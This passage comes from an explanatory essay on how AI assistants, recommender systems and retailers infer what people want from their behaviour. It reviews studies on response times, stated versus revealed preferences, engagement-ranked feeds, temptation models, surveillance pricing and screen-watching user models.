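The researchers then tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers. These times were a poor guide to how strongly people preferred one answer. The annotators also had to rate the answers on several qualities and justify their preferences, which probably added time unrelated to the strength of those preferences. MultiPref is only one dataset, and timing may work better when people only have to choose.

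Two other clues did better. Four people had judged each pair of answers, and using their level of agreement raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points. Using the annotators' statements of whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement is little help to a personal assistant, though, because other people don't get to decide questions such as whether its user should be asleep.

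### A fast choice need not be an impulsive one

Someone who reopens a video app within two seconds may be acting on impulse, or may find the app much better than the alternatives. Many psychologists distinguish processing that a stimulus triggers automatically from deliberate processing that can override it, as Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Rethinking fast and slow*. Since automatic responses should be faster, some researchers have concluded that fast choices are automatic. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue against inferring the type of processing from speed, because a choice can also be fast when one option is much better for the person.

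They imagine two researchers who each test whether people instinctively favour ale or bourbon. One happens to offer good ales and cheap bourbons, so people quickly choose ale. The other offers good bourbons and cheap ales, so people quickly choose bourbon. Each researcher could announce that people instinctively favour the drink that was better in that experiment.

Krajbich and colleagues found the same problem in choices between money now and money later, a common laboratory test of temptation. They used an existing dataset in which 41 people had each made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. Over all the choices, people were about equally fast whichever they picked. But in the trials where the immediate $25 was especially attractive, people took an average of 1,152 milliseconds to choose it and 1,257 to choose the delayed money, which made taking the immediate money look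 instinctive. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one offer over the other.

Which choice was slower also depended on the person. Impatient people were slower when they chose to wait, and patient people were slower when they took the money immediately, so a fast choice was often just the one that person usually made.

Krajbich and colleagues found a similar pattern when 25 people decided how to divide money between themselves and someone else. The selfish choices were faster, at 2,822 milliseconds against 3,100, but participants made the selfish choice 64% of the time, and the difference again disappeared after the researchers allowed for strength of preference. These are small samples. A third experiment is more convincing because the researchers deliberately changed the pattern. An influential earlier study had found that people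 who decided faster gave more to a group fund, and had taken this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues repeated it at three levels of personal cost. Faster deciders gave more at one level, as in the original study, but gave less at another, and at the remaining level speed was unrelated to giving.

These results don't rule out impulses, but an assistant that treated speed as a sign of temptation would often pick out people who simply like watching films and miss anyone who gives in slowly.

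More recent work suggests that the meaning of a delay also varies with personality. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026) asked 652 people to choose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four people. The most generous division cost the chooser 6 points, worth €0.18. Among people who often try to see things from others' point of view, those who took longer were modestly less generous, but the researchers found no reliable relationship among people who seldom do this. They needed a questionnaire to tell the two groups apart, so in this study an observer could not have interpreted the delays without also asking people about themselves. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of the field, advises against drawing firm conclusions yet about how response times relate to concern for others.

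### Showing an assistant or telling it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) directly compared watching people with asking them. In the study, 267 adults in the United States each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their own choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

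Ellis and Huang gave one AI agent the person's first 13 choices and gave another only the written instructions. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to predict the 13 new choices. Participants had a reason to choose and write carefully, because an agent's decision could determine their bonus.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
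| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries that were easy to compare | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The agent given the choices did better, and the difference is too consistent across participants to be due to chance. But it is only three percentage points, or less than half a choice in 13. Neither agent did much better than the one given no information about the person, which already got most answers right because people tend to agree about lotteries. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so this level of accuracy didn't require a language model.

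Two informative choices were enough to match the written instructions. They could be either choices between lotteries that were hard to compare or choices from a set designed to reveal inconsistencies. This is a reason to collect less data. An assistant that needs to know how someone feels about risk might learn as much from two good questions as from a paragraph of instructions, without keeping a log of their spending.

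The written instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write, and many didn't find the right words. When an AI wrote a description from the same person's choices, an agent using that description did about as well as one that saw the choices, so words could convey most of what the choices revealed. The AI's descriptions were about six times as long as the participants' and used "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

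Results also varied widely around the averages. The agent that saw the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The results depended heavily on how often people contradicted themselves. For example, standard theory says that someone who takes a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one should also take a 25% chance of the smaller prize over a 20% chance of the larger one, because both probabilities have been divided by four. Many people choose the chance at the larger prize instead.

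Ellis and Huang looked for four inconsistencies of this sort, and three-quarters of participants showed at least one. For people who showed none, the two agents were about equally accurate. Each additional inconsistency reduced accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Another possibility is that some of their choices were mistakes, which they would not think to include in their instructions.

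Participants weren't good at judging which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, leaving out ties, which is not reliably different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Preferring to give instructions could still be reasonable, because the experiment measured only accuracy, and someone might accept a slightly less accurate assistant in order to decide what it knows.

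Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both sources and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different choices. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, followed them in 49%. Ellis and Huang think the two companies' training methods may explain the difference. If the same holds for assistants, the model a developer picks will partly determine whether the person who wrote "I want to be asleep by midnight" gets help going to sleep or is offered another episode.

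### When a good prediction misses the value

Ellis and Huang scored agents on whether they predicted the person's next choice, so an agent got credit for correctly predicting a mistake. This may not matter much for small lotteries, but it would for someone like the smoker who wishes to quit. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences diverge because of something like present bias, the person's true preferences may be unclear, which makes the agents harder to evaluate.

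Testing whether a system has learned a person's value, rather than a habit, requires cases where the two would lead to different choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test for language models. It gives the example of someone who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. A health assistant might learn that the person wants to understand and decide about their own care, or it might learn only to recommend family doctors.

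The benchmark is designed to create coincidences like this. A model might read about a user who repeatedly chooses AI tools that avoid harming people and adapt to their users over tools that correct past errors but never adapt. The user may care about avoiding harm, or may just like adaptable software. The model must then predict whether the user will choose a tool that avoids harm but doesn't adapt or one that corrects errors and adapts. The score is the share of cases in which the model predicts that the user will follow the value (here, avoiding harm) rather than the surface feature (adaptability). A model that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

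Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models scored 0.30 on average, all scored below 0.5, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33.

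A low score doesn't always mean the model made an error. The user's choices fit both explanations equally well, so they can't show which one is right, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that people don't always choose according to their values. This may also be why models did no better after 40 examples than after 5. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, more data can't settle a question when every possible answer fits the data. The score does show that the models assumed by default that the user cared about the surface feature.

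The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because the models were told which kind of explanation to prefer. They seem to have had trouble identifying the value, since they did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented. Human volunteers who knew the user's value also predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, but they weren't asked to work out the value from examples, so we don't know how people would score on the benchmark.

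All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark is also deliberately harder than real life, where values and surface features rarely coincide every time. But some real records come close. If someone stays up late only to watch films with a sister who lives abroad, an assistant could easily notice the films and the late hour but miss that the sister is the reason.

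### Asking with follow-up questions

Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment wrote their instructions alone and in one go. A conversation might help people work out what they mean. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Blair, Larson and Law tested this with a system built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The system shows someone a few examples of a software agent's behaviour and asks for their opinion of each. It then guesses which features the person is relying on, suggests others and asks whether these matter. Finally, it asks about an example for which it can't confidently predict the person's judgement.

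In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small simulated farm was being respectful to its neighbours. The system predicted their later judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that collected examples and explanations but didn't prompt people to reflect. In the second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when any option would harm someone. Accuracy was 65% with the reflective conversation and 53% without it, but the size of that gain is very uncertain with so few people. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average, which is long for someone who wants help with a small decision.

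The farm study also showed that an assistant learns little from a word like "respect" on its own. Participants used 12 features in total to judge it, and only one pair used exactly the same set. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed on its own plot, while three others each considered seven features. A model trained on everyone's judgements together did no better than chance.

People agreed more about the car, and a much simpler method worked better there. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements predicted their other judgements with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the conversation, which had used only six examples. Given enough examples, people's judgements on specific cases can be more useful than a discussion of their principles. People can still provide these judgements by answering questions, without being watched at home.

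Several participants began the conversation with a simple idea of respect and broadened it after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. This may have benefited them if it helped them notice something they already cared about. It also complicates the results, because participants had the conversation before making the judgements that the system had to predict. The system may have succeeded partly by influencing those judgements. Kanwal and Tran's worry that a question can shape the preference it is meant to measure applies even more to a system that offers people a list of reasons.

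People may also need prompting because they forget things. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people asked to list their objectives often left out some they later recognised as important. An assistant could suggest possible omissions based on what it has seen. But Molinaro and colleagues argue that inference can't fully capture what someone wants, since many of their priorities and constraints never appear in the data. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals from an AI, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded.

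They therefore recommend that an AI suggest goals and the person decide which to adopt. Their paper argues for this combination but doesn't test it. For the person at midnight, it might mean that the assistant waits until the next afternoon, mentions that they set a limit of eleven o'clock and overrode it four times this week, and asks whether they still want it. To ask that, the assistant needs to know when the person set and overrode the limit, but it doesn't need screenshots, cursor tracking or a microphone in the bedroom.

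## What happened when online platforms inferred wants from behaviour

Online platforms infer what people want from what they do, on a far larger scale than any laboratory. Their experience suggests that behaviour is a good guide to whether people will come back, but a poorer guide to what they say they want to see. Some companies also use a customer's hesitation for purposes that have little to do with helping the customer.

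### How a feed gets its order

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. On a platform like Twitter, now called X, people publish about 400 million posts a day, and each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The system removes illegal material, narrows the rest to a set of candidates, and ranks those.

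The ranking depends mainly on predicted *engagement*, which means measured use of a platform, such as clicks, viewing time and replies. For each candidate, the system estimates how likely this particular person is to respond in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, explain. They included replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

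score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(linger) + …

The full formula often has hundreds of further terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

The weights a platform gives to predicted actions can matter more than the predictions themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply 27. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. A provocative political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The political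 post ranks higher, although the person is five times as likely to like the photo.

Companies adjust the weights by showing a new version to some of their users, typically for a week or two, and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. They also track *retention*, which is whether people keep coming back. In 2012, YouTube began ranking for viewing time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

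Lingering is the closest thing to a pause in these formulas. It gets the same weight whether a person finds the post fascinating, confusing or upsetting, or has put the phone down to answer the door.

### How a well-meaning platform can make people worse off

A platform that isn't greedy and wants only to please its users may still give them a bad feed if it can see only how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider this case in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

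In their model, a person has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The model uses four numbers to describe what happens next.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of a video to system 2 while it still wants to watch | 2 |
| W | Value of what the person could do instead in the same time | 1 |
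| q | Chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more | 0.8 |
| p | Chance that a video hooks system 1, so that the person goes on to the next without thinking | Varies |

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, or five in the example, and each one leaves the person better off by v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the person leaves only when a video fails to hook system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average. The person gets nothing from them and loses W each time. Adding the phases together gives

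average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the person doesn't open the app. Here is what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Net benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
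| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

A platform can see its sessions double in length, take this as a sign that users are happier, and then lose them altogether. If it goes back to the version with the longest sessions that users would still visit, they will gain nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this always happens when versions differ only in moreishness, which is how strongly the content tempts users to keep going.

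A person can also benefit from a ten-video session. If p is 0 and the platform finds videos that hold system 2's interest for longer, raising q to 0.9, the person again watches ten videos but gains 10 instead of 0. The platform can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

Some moreishness may even help the person, if gripping videos are also better ones. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 towards 3. The person's benefit then peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55, and falls to zero only when p reaches about 0.9. A platform can also waste people's time without appealing to impulse, for example by offering a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do.

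Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell whether people want what they are watching, and most don't require observing anyone more closely. A platform could insert a suggested break. If many people leave as soon as it appears, they were probably watching on impulse. The platform could also track both how many people visit and how long they stay, since longer sessions with fewer visitors are a warning sign. Or it could ask people how much time they had meant to spend.

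Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 is right and openly treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones. The philosophical cases of Huckleberry Finn and Emily show how this could go wrong. In the model, an hour of silly videos that a tired person enjoyed but hadn't planned counts as a pure loss. Someone who thought the enjoyment had some value could call some of the same sessions a success.

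It also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts what a visit will be like. A naive person, like Alice walking past the donut shop, might keep opening the app when p is 0.9. She would watch 14 videos and lose 4 units each time, and the platform couldn't tell from her regular visits that she was worse off.

### Films that people meant to watch

To test for temptation outside a laboratory, researchers need a record of what people planned as well as what they did. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) used four months of such records from Quickflix, an Australian online DVD rental company, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Customers kept a ranked list of films they wanted, received them by post, and could hold three at a time indefinitely without a late fee. They listed films to watch in the future, then decided on the evening itself which one to watch.

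The researchers scored each film on a scale from "want" (mostly short-term pleasure) to "should" (mostly long-term benefit). They had 145 volunteers rate films, then used 500 of those films to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue from features such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary from 1942, was at the "should" extreme, and *Alien vs. Predator* was near the "want" extreme. On average, the same customer would keep the documentary about 1.5 days longer.

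The researchers then looked for reversals, in which a customer ranked one film above another but returned the second one first. Among 11,964 pairs of films, this happened in 13.3% of cases when the higher-ranked film was the worthier one, and in 11.3% when it was the more tempting one. The difference is consistent with present bias, and it is probably an underestimate, because some customers must have finished the first film before the second arrived.

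But a single reversal reveals little. Nearly half went the other way, with the customer moving on to the worthier film sooner than planned, so an assistant that took every reversal for a lapse would have been wrong about many of them. Milkman and colleagues also recorded only when films went out and came back, so a film kept for a month may have been watched on the first night or not at all.

As customers gained experience, they held the worthier films for less extra time. Milkman and colleagues take this as evidence that the delays weren't simply a sensible plan. Other research, including *Digital Addiction* by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), points to self-control problems on social media. Kleinberg and colleagues cite that paper and add that habit, which their own model leaves out, may explain much of people's overuse. The omission matters because the model attributes every decision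 to open the app to system 2, when the person at midnight may be opening it automatically.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) explains why recommending only worthy films tends to fail as a response. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

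In their model, each option has an *enrichment*, which is its real value to the person, and a *temptation*, which is its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ is the weight the person gives to enrichment when choosing. With λ at 0.25 and some invented values, the scores might look like this.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
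|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If a person would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary is useless, because they will gamble anyway. The popular science show is less enriching but tempting enough that they will watch it instead. Adding a cat video to the list would spoil this, since they would pick the cat video. For a student who would otherwise be studying, the documentary is the better recommendation, because it would leave them free to go back to work, while the science show would draw them away from their books.

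Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated people, where it produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings or by enrichment alone. It also did better in a test with real film ratings from the website MovieLens. For that test, they had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that ratings measured only enrichment. They haven't tried the method on people using a live service.

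The method also needs information about the rest of a person's life, since the best recommendation depends on what they would do instead. Anwar and colleagues suggest using brief surveys to learn how enriching the alternatives are. A developer who wanted to observe those alternatives directly would have to monitor far more than what people do in a video app. Offering a student something dull so that they stop watching and study is also a way of managing the student, even if the developer means well.

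### Which behaviour reflects what people value

Platforms record many kinds of behaviour, and some may reflect people's values better than others. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) expected a recommender to pick up more prejudice from quick, automatic behaviour than from deliberate choices. In a laboratory experiment, people chose films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers varied to suggest the participant's own social group or a different one. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones. Because the researchers decided at random whom to rush, they didn't have to assume that quick choices were impulsive.

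They then compared two parts of Facebook. The News Feed learns largely from how people scroll past their friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose with more care. Users said how much they wanted to see each post or suggested friend. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race below equally wanted posts by friends of the user's own race. Own-race posts from the least wanted quarter ranked almost as high as other-race posts from the next quarter up. The News Feed in India showed a similar gap between Hindus and Muslims. The researchers found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions in either country. They acknowledge that the two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

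Milli and colleagues made a similar comparison on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets shown in date order. For political tweets, they rated the ranking's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about that side afterwards. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking increased the time people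 spent on the platform, so at least for politics, people's behaviour and their stated preferences favoured different rankings.

Milli and colleagues also tried reordering the tweets each person saw according to that person's answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that on Facebook, ranking by what people said they wanted showed them less content from people of their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. On political questions, then, people may prefer their own side on reflection as well as on impulse. However, Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to reorder, and half of those came from the engagement-based ranking.

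The newest evidence, from August 2026, compares feeds with people's values. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values, using a standard list of 19 values such as caring, tradition and achievement, and had a language model identify the values expressed by posts in their feeds. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings of the values) to 1 (identical rankings). Posts from accounts that people followed agreed moderately with their values, at 0.302. But the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly opposed to the users' own, at −0.150. A feed may still suit its reader on the whole, because the algorithm chooses from posts that mostly match the reader's values.

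The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a second study, the match was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, so the result for Republicans is uncertain.

To explain the gap, Epstein and colleagues examined what people did with the posts they saw. Reposts matched people's values best, followed by likes. Replies hardly matched them at all (0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to argue. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show more posts like the one that provoked it. The study doesn't prove that this happens, and it covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

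These results complicate the idea that deliberate behaviour is the better guide. The specialists at the workshop thought that responses requiring more effort, such as long comments, were worth more for retention. But replies seem to be further from what people value than likes are, even though they take more effort. Effort shows that a post mattered to someone, but that person may wish it had never appeared.

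### Surveys, buttons and plain language

Platforms know about these problems, and many now ask people what they think of individual posts. Facebook has asked whether a post was "worth your time", and YouTube asks viewers to rate videos. Few people see any given survey, so the companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys.

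The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 is perfect. They can still be useful in aggregate. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

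Answers also depend on how the question is asked. People rarely give anything below a 4 on a five-point scale, and asking whether a post angers them gets different results from asking whether it would anger others. A company can exploit this by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that supports a change it already wanted to make.

Another problem with buttons such as "see less" is that hardly anyone presses them. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any control other than the follow button. Defaults also matter a great deal. According to a document from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people would rather not see like counts.

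People rarely use the feedback buttons on platforms, but their clicks are informative. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small "x" in the corner of a post to predict what other people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts by 8–10%. Facebook got this improvement from deliberate clicks, without having to interpret pauses. Some people, however, use such buttons to push down posts they want to hide from others.

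Broader feelings are much harder to shift. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone six months without the recent changes. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that feeds don't affect well-being, since these experiments miss effects such as changes in what people choose to publish.

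Some at the workshop hoped that generative AI would let people steer a feed by describing in plain language what they wanted to see. They were speculating, and they saw two obstacles. People who won't press a button may not write a sentence either, and the AI would need to know enough about each post to follow their instructions. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang suggests a third obstacle, because many participants couldn't find the right words even with a bonus at stake.

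### Where behaviour does better than asking

Despite all this, people seem to get something they want from ranking by predicted engagement, because they use the platforms more with it than without it. In 2020, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed. Over the next three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. A chronological feed isn't necessarily better, either. Facebook's contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources, partly because the usual ranking also includes measures of quality.

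People may spend more time on a platform just because its content is harder to stop consuming, as the two-system model shows. Retention is stronger evidence of what they want, because they have to decide to come back. Two experiments suggest that measuring it can correct mistakes that come from relying on short-term behaviour. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, viewing time was down by 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases the company could have learned which version people preferred by waiting, without a survey or a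 more detailed record of each person. This argument is limited because people also return out of habit to things they wish they could give up.

According to Kleinberg and colleagues, surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than observing behaviour does. An internal Facebook document described measures of how users felt about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". But a platform can survey a random sample of users, while clicks come disproportionately from a small and very active minority. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a good guide, and relying on engagement only there.

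Another improvement is to look at who responded to a post as well as how many people did. Facebook found in 2020 that comments tended to be of higher quality when people with different politics engaged with them. But to use this signal, the company has to estimate its users' politics.

### Hesitation as a commercial signal

A company may be interested in hesitation because it wants people to hesitate less. Das and Kramer's 2013 study measured posts that Facebook users typed and then held back, which are a loss to the platform because a social network depends on what people share. But a user who deletes a post may have remembered that a colleague would read it, or decided to be kind. If a company treated every abandoned draft as a problem and redesigned its site to prevent it, it would be working against the value that made the person stop.

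Shops can use hesitation more directly, to set prices. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) released initial findings on *surveillance pricing*, which uses data about individual customers to set the prices they see. The staff had examined documents from six companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. They found that retailers can track and use behaviour as slight as moving a mouse across a page or leaving products unbought in an online basket. The firms that provide surveillance pricing services had at least 250 clients, ranging from grocery stores to clothing shops.

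The drift-diffusion model suggests why such data could be valuable. If someone takes a long time over a purchase, the product and the money are probably close in value to them, and a small discount might persuade them to buy. Someone who buys at once might have paid more. A shop can profit from these inferences without knowing whether the customer was tempted, cautious or distracted, as long as it is right often enough. An assistant meant to help the customer has to get the reason for the hesitation right, and it may need the same data to try.

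The findings don't show how often a pause changes a price. The FTC can publish information from this kind of inquiry only in aggregated or anonymous form, so its examples are hypothetical. In one, a company identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results. The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings. The agency also asked shoppers, businesses and workers to report their experiences.

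## What tests of watching assistants and privacy safeguards show

An assistant that works for one person has less room for error than a shop that sets prices. Researchers have recently built several assistants that watch a screen and write down what the user seems to want, and companies have added related features to chatbots and smartwatches. Users judged most of the inferences accurate but found some unwelcome. Available safeguards protect the raw recordings better than they protect the inferences.

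### How a general user model works

A general user model, or GUM, is a list of statements about a person that a program compiles by watching what they do on a computer. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built one that can learn from screenshots, emails or notifications.

When the person types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot, and an AI model describes what is on the screen and what the person did. The description then goes through a privacy audit based on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. A language model accepts or blocks the description based on the kind of data, whom it concerns, who would receive it and what the person has shared before. It should accept a work email about a conference and block a bank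 password.

If the description passes, the model explains what the description suggests about the person, turns that explanation into a statement, and rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10. The program then retrieves related statements from the list, giving less weight to older ones, and the model revises any that the new evidence supports or contradicts.

In one of the paper's examples, the list includes a statement that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. A new statement is that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6. The model combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10. The original statements describe what the user did, but the combined one adds a judgement that the recipes were a distraction. In the same way, a record of someone closing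 and reopening a video app could become a confident statement that they struggle to stop watching at night.

Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses the list to make suggestions. To decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption, Gumbo estimates the probability p that the person would find it useful, the benefit B if they do, the cost F of an unwanted interruption, and the cost M of staying silent when help was wanted. It interrupts if

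pB − (1 − p)F > −pM

which is the same as p > F/(B + F + M). Suppose that an offer to lock the video app has a benefit of 3, that an unwanted offer costs 6, and that a missed opportunity costs 1. Gumbo would then make the offer only if it put the chance of its being useful above 60%. However, a language model estimates all four numbers from the same list of statements. If the list mistakes a wish for a temptation, the model will probably overestimate both the benefit of the offer and the chance that the person wants it.

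### How accurate the inferences were

Eighteen people each let the program read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements about them. They rated 76% of the statements as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Versions that couldn't retrieve or revise earlier statements were about as accurate (73–74%), but participants preferred the full version's statements in 62% of comparisons.

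Shaikh and colleagues describe the confidence ratings as well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the statements are true. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The program scored 0.17, where lower is better, but giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18. So the ratings were only slightly more informative than the overall average, even though the highest ones were reliable.

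Participants also judged statements about themselves, and general statements are easy to agree with. One accurate statement was that the person was "proactive about managing their notifications and email subscriptions", which many people would accept. One participant recommended the program as a replacement for zodiac signs and personality types.

In a second study, five people ran Gumbo on their computers for five days. It watched silently on the first day and made suggestions on the other four. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 50%. The score was poor because Gumbo's confidence ratings were too low, which Shaikh and colleagues consider safer than ratings that are too high.

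Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent, and two of the five asked to keep the system afterwards. One participant received a moving plan that accounted for their budget, their roommate and their worries about the move. Another watched streams of video games, and Gumbo inferred which characters interested him from where and how long he paused and which parts he replayed. It then found other streamers who played the same characters, and he went on to watch them. His pauses helped the assistant find something he liked, but pausing a stream to look at a character is a deliberate act with an obvious purpose, unlike the forty seconds at midnight.

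Five people are too few to show how most users would react, and these five all knew the researchers or knew someone who did. One of them said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

### Accurate but unwelcome

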